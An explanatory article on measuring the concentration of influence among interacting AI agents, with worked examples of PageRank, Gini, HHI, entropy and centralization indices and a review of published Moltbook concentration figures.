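# Measuring how unequally influence is spread in networks of AI agents

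## What counts as influence among AI agents

An AI agent is a program that takes several steps towards a goal and can exchange messages with other agents. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text from a prompt. The surrounding software gives the model a task and any incoming messages, then carries out the actions specified in its output, such as sending a reply, casting a vote, searching the web or handing off work to another agent. When many agents interact, a few may come to shape what the rest write and decide. Researchers describe this inequality with indices that economists built for incomes and market shares. The best known is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where all agents have equal influence, to nearly 1, where one agent has almost all of it.

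Influence has no unit comparable to dollars for income, and researchers use the word for several different quantities.

There are still practical reasons to want the figure. Agents take one another's output as input, so an error by an agent that many others read can spread widely. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examines a population in which agents recommend items one after another and each recommendation raises a popularity count that later agents see, so a poor early pick can influence every later choice. A group can also be less diverse than it looks. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put models of different sizes into one discussion and saw the others adopt the larger model's opinion, so counting the models would have overestimated the number of independent opinions. Operators would also like a warning sign.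 Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Let There Be Claws* that risk assessment of a whole platform should consider how concentrated attention is as well as what single accounts do.

### Where researchers look for it

The measurements come from task teams, simulated societies and open platforms.

A task team divides one job among several agents. MetaGPT, a framework reviewed in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), imitates the workflow of software development by writing standard operating procedures into the agents' prompts. Other teams have no fixed procedure, and agents pass partial results to whichever agent can use them. Influence matters in a task team because it determines whose judgement ends up in the finished work.

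In a simulated society, researchers give agents personas and a shared situation and let them interact for several rounds. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), eight agents, or twenty in a larger version, harvest from a common stock that partly regrows after each round. The simulation ends if they exhaust the stock. Some agents stand as candidates and draft policies, the others vote, and all of them discuss the result after the harvest.

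Open platforms are public sites where agents set up by different people meet without a common task. Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026. Chirper.ai, an older site, resembles X. A person writes a short description of a character, and the platform then runs the agent without further direction. "Agent" has a looser meaning on such sites. Price and colleagues apply it to any Moltbook account that can post, comment or vote, because one cannot tell from public data how much of an account's behaviour comes from a program and how much from a person prompting it.

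In a team or a simulation, the researcher controls every agent and can rerun an episode with one message removed, whereas on an open platform the researcher usually has only a log of a single run.

### From a log to a network

A log records which agent commented on which agent's post, and when. To turn it into an interaction network, a researcher makes each agent a node and draws a directed edge (an arrow) from the agent that replies to the agent that receives the reply. The weight of the edge from agent *i* to agent *j*, written $w_{ij}$, is the number of times *i* replied to *j*.

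Studies using that scheme differ in what they count as an edge. Price and colleagues count comments on posts, excluding agents' comments on their own posts. Li and colleagues also count replies to comments, with the edge running to the author of the original comment. The simulated harvesters of Faulkner and colleagues have no reply button, so an edge gains a weight of 1 each time an agent mentions another by name or nominates it to speak next. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) draws an edge when one Chirper.ai agent follows another, which records a standing link rather than a conversation.

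The arrows are easy to read backwards. If C comments on B's post, the arrow runs from C to B, but any influence runs the other way, because B's text reached C. In *Measuring user influence on Twitter*, a survey of work on human users, Riquelme and González-Cantergiani (2015) note that a "follow" edge points one way in some models and the opposite way in others. Anyone comparing two studies has to check the direction of the arrows first, because reversing them swaps the agents that receive most with the agents that send most.

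An agent's in-degree is the number of different agents with an edge pointing to it, and its out-degree is the number of different agents it has an edge to. Adding up the weights of these edges gives its in-strength and out-strength. An agent that receives a hundred comments from a single other agent has an in-degree of 1 and an in-strength of 100, so it matters which measure a study reports.

Logs are also incomplete. When Price and colleagues collected their data, Moltbook's public interface returned at most 100 comments per post, so the network is missing edges from the busiest posts. The interface gave vote totals without the voters' names, so a researcher can measure how unequally agents receive votes but cannot draw a network of who votes for whom. Researchers must also decide which accounts to count as nodes. The same data include 15,083 accounts that posted or commented at least once,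 but only 14,067 appear in the comment network, because the rest never commented and received no comments on their posts. Accounts that registered but never posted or commented are not in the data at all.

### PageRank

In-degree treats every reply alike. PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, gives a reply more weight when it comes from an agent that itself ranks highly. For *N* agents, the score of agent *i* is

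$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{j}PR(j)\,\frac{w_{ji}}{s_j}$$

where the sum runs over the agents that replied to *i*, and $s_j$ is the out-strength of *j*, the total number of replies that *j* sent. Each agent thus hands its own score on to the agents it replied to, in proportion to how often it replied to each. The definition is circular, since every score depends on others, so a computer starts from equal scores and repeats the calculation until the numbers stop moving. The scores add up to 1.

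The number *d* is the damping factor, which studies usually set to 0.85. PageRank can be explained by imagining a reader who moves through the network. With probability 0.85, the reader picks one of the current agent's replies at random and moves to the agent it addressed; with probability 0.15, the reader jumps to an agent chosen at random from the whole network. An agent's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run. Without the jumps, the reader could get stuck between two agents that replied only to each other, giving them the whole score, and an agent that received no replies would score zero. With the jumps, every agent scores at least (1 − *d*)/*N*. An agent that receives replies but never sends any needs separate treatment, because the reader has no reply to follow from there. Price and colleagues use the standard fix, which spreads that agent's score evenly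 over the whole network.

### One exchange, scored four ways

An invented example shows how much these numbers can differ. Four agents, A, B, C and D, must order a part from supplier X or supplier Y. Before they talk, A, B and D each privately record a choice of X, and C records a choice of Y. B opens a thread with the case for X. A replies to B with a question, B answers, and A replies to B twice more. C then replies to B once, pointing out that X's quotation leaves out delivery and that Y is cheaper. A acknowledges this in a reply to C. D, the only agent with permission to spend money, replies to B that it has ordered from Y. Suppose a researcher then reruns the exchange four times, blanking out a different agent's messages each time. Only removing C's message changes any agent's final choice, and without it A, B and D all stay with X.

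| Agent | Messages sent | Replies received | PageRank | Other agents whose choice it changed | Can place the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 | no |
| B | 2 | 5 | 0.43 | 0 | no |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 3 | no |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | yes |

An agent's *activity* is the number of messages it sends, and A leads. Its *attention* is the number of replies it receives, and B leads. PageRank refines the count of attention, with odd effects in a group this small. A and C each received one reply, yet A scores more than three times as high because its reply came from B, which replied to nobody else and so passed on its whole score. The formula Li and colleagues print divides by out-degree and leaves out how often one agent replied to another, which raises C's score from 0.12 to 0.20 for the same exchange.

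*Influence* is the change in other agents' outputs or choices that an agent causes. Measuring it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and researchers use different baselines for that comparison. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's decision after it has seen a dissenting answer with the decision it made alone. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of information, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the answer changes. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) adds a condition in which the agent receives a neutral message of the same format, which separates the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message.

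Under the removal test, information that supports an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence. If two agents had both pointed out the missing delivery charge, deleting either message alone might have changed nothing, in which case both agents would have scored zero.

*Power* is a lasting ability to decide outcomes or allocate resources, whether or not its holder uses it. In the example, D has power. It sent one message, drew no replies and changed nobody's mind, so it would rank last on every count in a study of the thread. Yet D could have ordered from X over the objections of the other three, and could still do so next week. A single exchange would never reveal this, so a researcher would have to read the permission settings, or watch many exchanges and see who prevails when agents disagree.

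The elected leaders in the study by Faulkner and colleagues come fairly close to power in this sense. Every agent receives the winner's policy before the harvest, and only the winner sees the true harvest figures and opens the discussion by reporting on them. The office still gives less power than D's permission, since each agent then decides privately how much to take, and a new election follows in the next round. The study measures the agents' standing in the discussion separately, from mentions and nominations, so an agent that loses the vote can still be the one the others name often.

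### What the published figures count

The distinction between activity and influence predates research on AI agents. Riquelme and González-Cantergiani sorted the measures for Twitter users into activity, popularity and influence, and noted that there are about as many criteria for an influential user as there are techniques for ranking one. Research on agents has adopted both the measures and the loose vocabulary.

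Most published concentration figures for agent networks measure activity or attention, because logs record these directly. Price and colleagues define activity as the posts and comments an agent writes, and attention as the upvotes its posts receive. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) likewise treats in-degree as attention. Other papers describe similar measures as influence. Li and colleagues use PageRank to quantify "overall influence", *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) uses it for "structural influence", and Faulkner and colleagues describe incoming mentions as a measure of "direct influence". Any of these scores would rank B first among the four agents above, even though C settled the matter.

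Attention still carries some information about influence, because a message has to reach an agent before it can change what the agent does, and a reply is fair evidence that the message arrived. But the reply may be a refusal, a greeting or a stock phrase, and an agent that reads a post and changes course without writing anything adds no edge to the network.

A log can support a better estimate of influence if it also shows how behaviour changes over time. Fadaei and colleagues scored how masculine or feminine each Chirper.ai agent's language was each week, then tested whether the score drifted towards the average of the accounts the agent followed. Agents that already write alike are more likely to follow one another, which can look like influence. The researchers therefore modelled the choice of whom to follow separately, and estimated the drift again with a statistical method meant to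 correct for this tendency.

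## How the Gini coefficient and related indices are computed

The Gini coefficient measures, as a single number, how unequal a list of values is, with one value for each agent. The values can be replies received, messages sent, PageRank scores or any other quantity that cannot be negative. The exchange in which A, B, C and D ordered a part is small enough to calculate its Gini coefficient by hand.

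### From the Lorenz curve to a formula

Sorted from fewest replies to most, the agents are D with none, A and C with one each, and B with five, for a total of seven. The bottom quarter of the agents has 0 per cent of the replies, the bottom half has 1/7 (14 per cent), the bottom three quarters have 2/7 (29 per cent), and all four have 100 per cent. The Lorenz curve joins these points, with the fraction of agents on the horizontal axis and their share of the replies on the vertical axis. The American economist Max Lorenz introduced it in 1905 to describe wealth. If every agent had received the same number of replies, the curve would follow the diagonal, called the line of equality. Any inequality makes the curve sag below that line.

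The Italian statistician Corrado Gini proposed his coefficient in 1912. It equals twice the area between the line of equality and the Lorenz curve. The area under the line of equality is 0.5 and the area under the four agents' curve is 0.232, so the area between them is 0.268 and the Gini coefficient is 0.536.

Researchers rarely draw the curve to get the figure. They sort the values so that $x_1$ is the smallest and $x_n$ the largest, and compute

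$$G = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,x_i$$

Here $T$ is the total of the values, and the term in brackets is a weight that depends only on an agent's rank. With four agents the weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the weighted sum is 0 − 1 + 1 + 15 = 15. Dividing by $nT$, which is 4 × 7 = 28, again gives 0.536. *The Families that Stay Together* (2025) applies this formula to ties among Philippine politicians, and *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies it to how often a recommender system shows each item.

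A different-looking version compares agents in pairs. Barnes, Nicosia and Clegg (2022), in *Measuring Equality and Hierarchical Mobility on Abstract Complex Networks*, put a node's degree where economists put income:

$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\bar{x}}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of agents. The two formulas always agree, and the pairwise one shows that the expected gap between two agents drawn at random, allowing the same agent twice, is 2*G* times the average. For the four agents that is 1.07 times 1.75, or about 1.9 replies.

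The coefficient can be computed for any list of numbers, so a single exchange has several Ginis. Among the four agents, it is 0.31 for messages sent, 0.37 for PageRank and 0.54 for replies received. It is 0.75 for the number of other agents whose choice each agent changed, because only C changed any. PageRank scores are more equal than replies received partly because PageRank's random jumps give every agent the same minimum score, and adding the same amount to every score lowers the Gini. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, the Gini of PageRank scores cannot exceed 0.85 in any network.

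### The two ends of the scale

When one agent receives everything, only the largest weight in the formula counts, and the Gini coefficient reaches its maximum of (*n* − 1)/*n*. This maximum is 0.75 for four agents. For the simulated harvesters of Faulkner and colleagues, it would be 0.875 in the group of eight and 0.95 in the group of twenty, so the same Gini would be closer to the maximum in the smaller group.

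Multiplying the Gini coefficient by *n*/(*n* − 1) makes a monopoly always give 1. *Mind the Income Gap* (De Nicolò, Ferrante and Pacei, 2021) cites work by Jasso, Deltas and Davidson that uses the same correction for a related problem, which is that a small sample of households tends to understate inequality in the population. De Nicolò and colleagues extend the approximation by one step and get a factor of *n*/(*n* − 2), applied after subtracting terms for the sampling variation of the mean. A complete log of a team of agents is not a sample, so the more important reason for the correction is usually that the uncorrected maximum changes with *n*. Papers differ in which version they print. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015), a study of human deliberation, includes *N* − 1 in its formula. The *n*/(*n* − 1) factor raises the coefficient from 0.54 to 0.71 for the four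 agents and makes no visible difference for fifteen thousand.

The lowest possible Gini can be above zero. If 100 agents receive 30 replies between them, at least 70 agents get none, and the lowest possible Gini is 0.7. *Selective Exposure shapes the Facebook News Diet* (2019) gives the minimum for one user's likes across Facebook pages. With *m* likes and *n* pages, it is (*n* − *m*)/*n* when *m* is no larger than *n*, and about 0 when *m* is larger. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) corrects for this minimum when it measures how narrowly each user of Moltbook or Reddit concentrates comments on a few communities.

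Chance raises the Gini further. If every reply goes to an agent picked at random, the number each agent receives roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The Gini is then about 0.52 when agents receive one reply on average, and 0.18 when they receive ten. A Gini of 0.5 on a platform with few replies per agent may therefore reflect chance alone. Small samples of such counts also bias the estimate. *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025) derives this bias for Poisson and geometric counts, and subtracting it made the estimates more accurate on average in the paper's simulations.

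### Two shapes with the same Gini

Reports of concentration often take the form "the top 10 per cent of agents hold half of the replies". If the top fraction *p* of agents holds a share *s*, and the agents inside each of the two groups are equal, then

$$G = s - p$$

If the top fraction *p* of agents holds a share *s* of the influence, and influence is spread equally within that group and within the rest, the Lorenz curve is two straight lines that meet *s* − *p* below the diagonal. The triangle between the curve and the diagonal has an area of half that distance. The Gini is twice the area, so it equals *s* − *p*. Any inequality within the groups raises the Gini, so *s* − *p* is the lowest value consistent with those shares.

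In an undirected network, where links have no arrows, ten agents form a star if one hub has a link to each of the nine others and there are no other links. The hub has a degree of 9 and the others have 1 each, for a total of 18. A tenth of the agents holds half of the degree, so *G* = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. In a two-tier group of ten, five agents might receive 18 per cent of the replies each and the other five 2 per cent each. Half of the agents then receive 90 per cent of the replies, so *G* = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The two coefficients are equal even though one agent dominates the star and five agents share most of the replies equally in the two-tier group.

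Other indices give the two different values, but they don't all rank the same one as more unequal. In the table, *p* is an agent's share of the total and *r* is its value divided by the average.

| Index | Calculation | Star | Two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Top-1 share | share of the largest agent | 50% | 18% |
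| Top-5 share | share of the five largest agents | 72% | 90% |
| Palma ratio | share of the top 10% divided by share of the bottom 40% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| HHI | sum of *p*² | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Effective number of agents | 1 / HHI | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Shannon entropy | sum of −*p* ln *p* | 1.79 | 1.93 |
| Theil index | average of *r* ln *r* | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Mean log deviation | average of −ln *r* | 0.37 | 0.51 |
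| Lorenz asymmetry coefficient | fraction of agents below the average, plus the share they hold | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The indices rank the two distributions differently because their Lorenz curves cross. If one curve lay entirely below the other, the Gini, the Theil index and every other measure that meets a few basic conditions would rank its distribution as more unequal. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on which part of the distribution an index weights most heavily.

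**Top-k share** is the fraction of the total held by the *k* largest agents. It is the easiest index to explain but also the easiest to manipulate, because the choice of *k* can reverse a comparison. The star is more concentrated at *k* = 1, but the two-tier group is more concentrated at *k* = 5. Some researchers set *k* as a percentage. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024) reports the share of Twitter engagements that goes to the top 1 per cent of users. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comments, adds the Palma ratio to the Gini because different structures can have the same Gini. The Palma ratio does not distinguish the two networks here, because the largest agent has nine times as much as a small one in both. It is also undefined when the bottom 40 per cent received nothing, because the divisor is then zero.

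**The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI)** comes from the study of market concentration. It sums the squared shares, so large agents count for much more than small ones. In the star, the hub contributes 0.25 of the total of 0.28, and the nine other agents together contribute 0.03. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026), a paper on biodiversity, notes that ecologists use the same sum as the probability that two randomly chosen individuals belong to one species. For agents, it is the probability that two replies drawn at random with replacement went to the same agent, which is 28 per cent in the star and 16 per cent in the two-tier group.

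The inverse of the HHI is the effective number of agents, meaning the number of equally influential agents that would give the same HHI. The star is as concentrated as a network of 3.6 equally influential agents. Political scientists call this quantity the Laakso-Taagepera index and use it to count parties, giving less weight to small ones.

**Shannon entropy**, from information theory, measures how uncertain an observer would be about which agent received a randomly drawn reply. It is 0 when one agent receives everything and ln *n* when all are equal, which for ten agents is 2.30. The raw values are hard to interpret, so ecologists take the exponential, which turns them into an effective number as well: 6.0 for the star and 6.9 for the two tiers. These numbers belong to one family, the Hill numbers, for which *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity*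 (2026) gives the formula

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At *q* = 0 the formula gives the number of agents with any share, as *q* approaches 1 it gives the exponential of Shannon entropy, and at *q* = 2 it gives 1 / HHI. Raising *q* gives the largest agents more weight. The star has 10, 6.0 and 3.6 effective agents at these three settings, and the two-tier group has 10, 6.9 and 6.1. The star's figures fall faster, which is a sign of a single dominant agent.

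**Generalized entropy** is a family of inequality indices with a dial, α:

$$GE(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n\,\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\Big(\frac{x_i}{\bar{x}}\Big)^{\alpha}-1\Big]$$

A large α makes the index sensitive to the top of the distribution, and a small α makes it sensitive to the bottom. The formula needs a limit at α = 1, which gives the Theil index, and at α = 0, which gives the mean log deviation. The star scores 0.51 on the Theil index and 0.37 on the mean log deviation, and the two-tier group scores the reverse because the two Lorenz curves are mirror images of each other. The mean log deviation has no finite value if any agent has zero, so it can't be used for most reply counts.

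De Nicolò and colleagues point out that generalized entropy always separates into inequality within groups and inequality between groups, while the Gini does so only in special cases. Suppose that the star's hub and four of the other agents run on one LLM, and the remaining five run on another. Inequality between the models then accounts for 0.10 of the Theil index of 0.51, and inequality within them accounts for 0.41. If the five large agents in the two-tier group ran on one model and the five small ones on another, the group's entire Theil index of 0.37 would come from inequality between the models. An operator could use this split to ask whether unequal attention follows the choice of model.

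The **Lorenz asymmetry coefficient**, which ecologists devised for plant sizes, can distinguish between distributions that have the same Gini. A value above 1 means that inequality comes mainly from a few very large agents, and a value below 1 means that it comes mainly from many small ones. Published formulas for small samples interpolate between the two agents on either side of the average, which gives 1.46 and 0.74 here instead of 1.4 and 0.6. The coefficient doesn't measure how much inequality there is, so it is only useful alongside a Gini.

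### Freeman's centralization

All of the indices so far work on a list of numbers and ignore who has links with whom. The sociologist Linton Freeman proposed a measure for the network itself. *A measure of centrality based on the network efficiency* restates his two requirements: the index should capture how far the most central node exceeds the others, and it should divide that excess by the largest one possible in a network of the same size. For degree, the result is

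$$C = \frac{\sum_{i}(d_{\max}-d_i)}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

where $d_i$ is the degree of agent *i* and $d_{\max}$ the highest degree. In the ten-agent star, nine agents each fall short of the hub by 8, which makes 72. The divisor is 9 × 8 = 72, so *C* = 1. This is no accident, since the divisor is the excess found in a star, and *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), a textbook, likewise describes the star as the most centralized network there can be.

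The same star has a Gini of 0.4 when its links are undirected. Each link adds one to the degree of the hub and one to the degree of another agent, so the hub has half of the total degree. If the nine other agents instead send the hub one reply each, and the researcher counts only replies received, the hub has the entire total and the Gini is 0.9. To interpret a Gini for degree, a reader therefore needs to know whether the links had a direction.

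Saberi and Aref (2025), in *Evaluating Global Measures of Network Centralization*, find that the undirected network with the highest degree Gini has a single link between two nodes and no other links. Its Gini is (*n* − 2)/*n*, or 0.8 for ten agents, while its Freeman index is 0.11. Even after they divide the Gini by its maximum, a star of any size scores exactly 0.5. They tested eleven measures against six axioms for centralization, including that a star must score 1 and that a network in which every node is linked to every other must score 0. The Gini met two of the six and Freeman's index met five. Freeman's index broke the axiom that, if no node is linked to all the others, linking one node to all the others should never lower the score. Saberi and Aref found a six-node network where doing so lowers Freeman's index from 0.7 to 0.6, correcting an earlier claim that the index met all six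 axioms.

The Gini coefficient still has practical advantages. *On a Notion of Graph Centrality Based on L1 Data Depth* (2024) notes that it works on any subset of the nodes and does not need a most-centralized network for comparison. Freeman's divisor assumes at most one link between two agents, so it is no longer the maximum when the data count repeated replies. For example, the two-tier group's figures make sense as shares of replies, but no ten-agent network with single links could produce them. Five agents with a degree of 9 would be linked to everyone, so every agent would have a degree of at least 5.

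Some papers also compute the entropy of the degree distribution, which is easy to confuse with the entropy of shares. It measures how varied the degrees are, based on the fraction of nodes with degree 1, degree 2 and so on. A star has only two different degrees, so this entropy is low, and Saberi and Aref found that it tends to zero as the star grows. It is zero for a ring, where every node has two neighbours. *Measure for degree heterogeneity in complex networks* (2016) defines heterogeneity by the diversity of degrees, and so finds the star nearly homogeneous.

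### Counting the silent

If ten agents each receive the same number of replies, their Gini coefficient is 0. Adding ninety registered agents that neither post nor receive anything raises it to *G* = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because a tenth of the agents now receive all the replies. The HHI stays at 0.1 and the effective number of agents at 10, because a share of zero adds nothing to a sum of squares. Shannon entropy is also unchanged. The share of the top 10 agents is 100 per cent before and after, but the share of the top 10 *per cent* rises from 10 to 100 per cent, because that group grows from one agent to ten.

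The general rule is short. If a fraction *a* of the agents has any replies, and the Gini among those agents alone is $G_a$, then the Gini over everyone is

$$G = 1 - a\,(1 - G_a)$$

Including accounts with no ties in the network can raise the Gini slightly or greatly. In the Moltbook data of Price and colleagues, about 7 per cent of the accounts that posted or commented are missing from the comment network. If the Gini in that network were 0.80, including them would raise it to 0.81. Including a further 100,000 accounts that had only registered would raise it to 0.98. In the deliberation study, which involved people, the Ginis for the optional online forum were also much higher when they included participants who never posted.

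Silent agents belong in the calculation if the question is how many of a platform's agents are heard at all, but not if it is how many sources an agent's reading comes from. In the second case, including many abandoned accounts would make influence look far more concentrated than it is. Publishing both $G_a$ and *a* lets readers compute the Gini either way. The effective number also helps, because it can distinguish networks that have the same Gini. The network in which nine agents all reply to one hub and the one with ten equal agents and ninety silent ones both have a Gini of 0.9, but their effective numbers are 1 and 10.

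### Which properties each index has

Economists judge inequality indices by a few formal properties. *Scale invariance* means that multiplying every value by the same number leaves the index unchanged, so a busy week can be compared with a quiet one. All ten indices in the table above have this property because they depend only on relative sizes. The *transfer principle* requires an index to show less inequality whenever some of the total moves from an agent with more to an agent with less without reversing their order. The literature uses *replication* for two different requirements about combining two identical populations. An inequality index should keep the same value, and an effective number should double.

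| Index | Attention moves from a larger to a smaller agent | Two identical populations side by side | Silent agents added | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | falls | unchanged | rises | How far are the agents from equality? |
| Top-k share (*k* a fixed number) | falls only if the transfer leaves the top *k* | falls | unchanged | How much do the leaders hold? |
| HHI | falls | halves | unchanged | How often do two random replies go to the same agent? |
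| Effective number | rises | doubles | unchanged | How many equal agents would be this concentrated? |
| Shannon entropy | rises | rises by ln 2 | unchanged | How hard is it to guess who received a reply? |
| Theil index | falls | unchanged | rises | How much inequality lies between groups? |
| Lorenz asymmetry | can go either way | unchanged | can go either way | Do a few large agents or many small ones account for the inequality? |
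| Freeman's centralization | falls only if the hub loses links | falls, unless already 0 | can go either way | How close is the network to a star? |

The Gini normally stays the same when a network is duplicated, but the correction by *n*/(*n* − 1) removes this replication property. Two copies of the ten-agent star have the same uncorrected Gini as one, 0.4, but the corrected figure drops from 0.44 to 0.42. For diversity measures, the replication test is whether duplicating the network doubles the value. Raw Shannon entropy fails this test and its exponential passes, as *The Hill numbers synthesize and generalize measures of trait polygenicity* (2026), a genetics paper, points out. Leinster proves in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) that every Hill number passes. According to the genetics paper, the Hill numbers are the only diversity measures that satisfy both replication and five further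 conditions, which is a strong reason to prefer them for measuring how many agents effectively count.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tested fifteen measures from signal processing against six criteria, including the three properties above and the requirement that adding members with nothing must raise the score. Only the Gini met all six. The square root of the HHI, also among the fifteen, meets the transfer and scale criteria but fails replication and does not change when members with nothing are added. The Gini met only two of Saberi and Aref's six axioms because those axioms describe domination by a hub, whereas Hurley and Rickard's criteria describe an unequal distribution of wealth. Meeting either set of criteria does not show that an index is the right one for influence among agents.

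Indices that satisfy the transfer principle can still differ in how strongly they react to a transfer. The Gini responds to ranks, so moving one reply from the first agent to the second lowers it exactly as much as moving one from the ninth to the tenth, even if thousands of replies separate the top two and the other two are nearly level. The HHI responds to the size of the gap, so the transfer between the top two would lower it far more. An operator worried about one agent pulling far ahead would see the change sooner in the HHI or the top-1 share.

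These indices don't depend on which agent has which value, so a platform where one agent leads every week can have the same weekly index values as one where the lead rotates.

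## Concentration figures reported for agent networks

Most published concentration figures for AI agents come from one site, Moltbook. A few come from simulated groups and from an arena where agents compete for credit. The studies use similar indices but apply them to different quantities.

### Moltbook since its launch

Moltbook's agents post in topic communities called submolts. They typically reach the site through OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), once the owner has installed Moltbook's instructions, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carries it out. It reads the feed, may comment on a post or write its own, and then stops until the next round.

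Moltbook grew very quickly. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, counted one post on 27 January, 44 the next day and about 7,400 on 30 January. By 2 February the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, an unsecured database let people pose as agents, and people had staged some of the posts that made the site famous. Some of the "agents" in every Moltbook dataset may therefore be human.

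Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta agreed on 10 March to buy the site and take its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Activity continued after the sale. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analyse more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, and find that a small minority is still far more active than the rest.

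The most recent description comes from the Brazilian magazine Exame, whose *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) sampled 24,538 posts through the public interface on 1 October. The ten most active accounts wrote 6 per cent of the sampled posts in the early phase and 52 per cent from June to September. The size of that increase may depend on which posts the interface returned, because the sample is less than 1 per cent of the size of the set that De Marzo and colleagues analysed. Between the same two periods, posts about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4 to 1.1 per cent of the sample, and posts about building agents rose from 15.7 to 27.6 per cent.

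### The Moltbook figures

Five sets of figures describe how unequal the site is.

| Study | Period (2026) | Accounts | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 that posted or commented | posts plus comments written | Gini 0.839 |
| *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* | up to 2 February | 17,417 that posted or commented | different agents replying to each agent | top 10% receive nearly half |
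| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 15,083 that posted or commented | posts written; upvotes received | Gini 0.601; Gini 0.992 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 120,811 that posted; 108,490 profiles | posts written; karma | Gini 0.779; Gini 0.935 |
| Exame | June–September | authors of a sample of posts | posts written | top ten accounts wrote 52% |

Karma is the reputation score that Moltbook attaches to an account.

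The Gini of 0.992 for upvotes on Moltbook is the same as if 0.8 per cent of accounts split all the upvotes evenly and the rest had none. That is about 80 of the 10,191 accounts that posted, or 120 of all 15,083. By the same conversion, the karma Gini corresponds to 6.5 per cent of accounts and the posting Gini of 0.601 to 40 per cent.

The share held by the top 10 per cent of agents determines the Gini only loosely. If a tenth of the agents receive half of the replies, the Gini is at least 0.4 and can be as high as 0.8, which it reaches if a fifth of the agents share all the replies equally. So the attention described in *Structural Divergence* is probably less concentrated than the upvotes in Price and colleagues' data, even though both papers describe the concentration as extreme.

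### Why the figures are hard to compare

Whether attention or production appears more concentrated can depend on the variable measured. Price and colleagues find that attention is far more concentrated than production, which is true when comparing upvotes with posts. Replies show the opposite pattern. In Holtz's reply network, agents on average received replies from 11.7 different agents and replied to 11.7, and these two averages are always equal because every edge has two ends. But the median agent received replies from 6 agents and replied to only 1, so a small group of agents did most of the replying, while the replies received were spread more widely. *Structural Divergence* also found that the number of agents replying to an agent has a steeper tail than the number an agent replies to. A steeper tail means fewer extreme values, which suggests that attention was more evenly spread than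 replying, although the paper interprets the steep tail as a sign of strong attention concentration.

The checklist probably explains the difference between votes and replies. Agents comment readily on whatever is in the feed, but they rarely vote. In Holtz's data, 94.6 per cent of posts received a comment, typically within 24 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3 per cent of comments had no upvotes, and that agents ignored a suggestion to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in the checklist. When votes are this scarce, a few popular posts can account for nearly all of them.

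Silent accounts raise the Gini, but all four academic studies in the table leave them out. If Price and colleagues had included all 1.5 million reported sign-ups, the Gini for posts would have risen from 0.601 to above 0.99, and the contrast with upvotes would almost have disappeared. If the 0.601 covers only the 10,191 accounts that posted, adding the nearly 4,900 that only commented would raise it to 0.73, close to the 0.779 from Zerhoudi and colleagues.

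The length of the collection period also affects the Gini. Price and colleagues found that the median account was active for 2.48 minutes. When most accounts stop almost at once and a few continue, the Gini of total posts rises with time even if no account changes its behaviour. Suppose ten agents each post once on the first day, and one of them keeps posting once a day. The Gini is 0 after one day and 0.72 after forty. The longer dataset also includes a burst on 11 and 12 February, when agents wrote up to 148,897 posts in a day and daily comments fell below 10,000. Price and colleagues had stopped collecting data three days earlier.

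A longer period matters even more if the distribution has a very heavy tail. Holtz estimates that the probability of an agent writing *y* messages falls roughly as $y^{-1.70}$. If that held for arbitrarily large *y*, the average would be infinite, and the Gini would approach 1 as the number of agents in the sample grew. A finite platform has a largest account, so its Gini stays below 1, but it depends partly on how many accounts the researcher collected.

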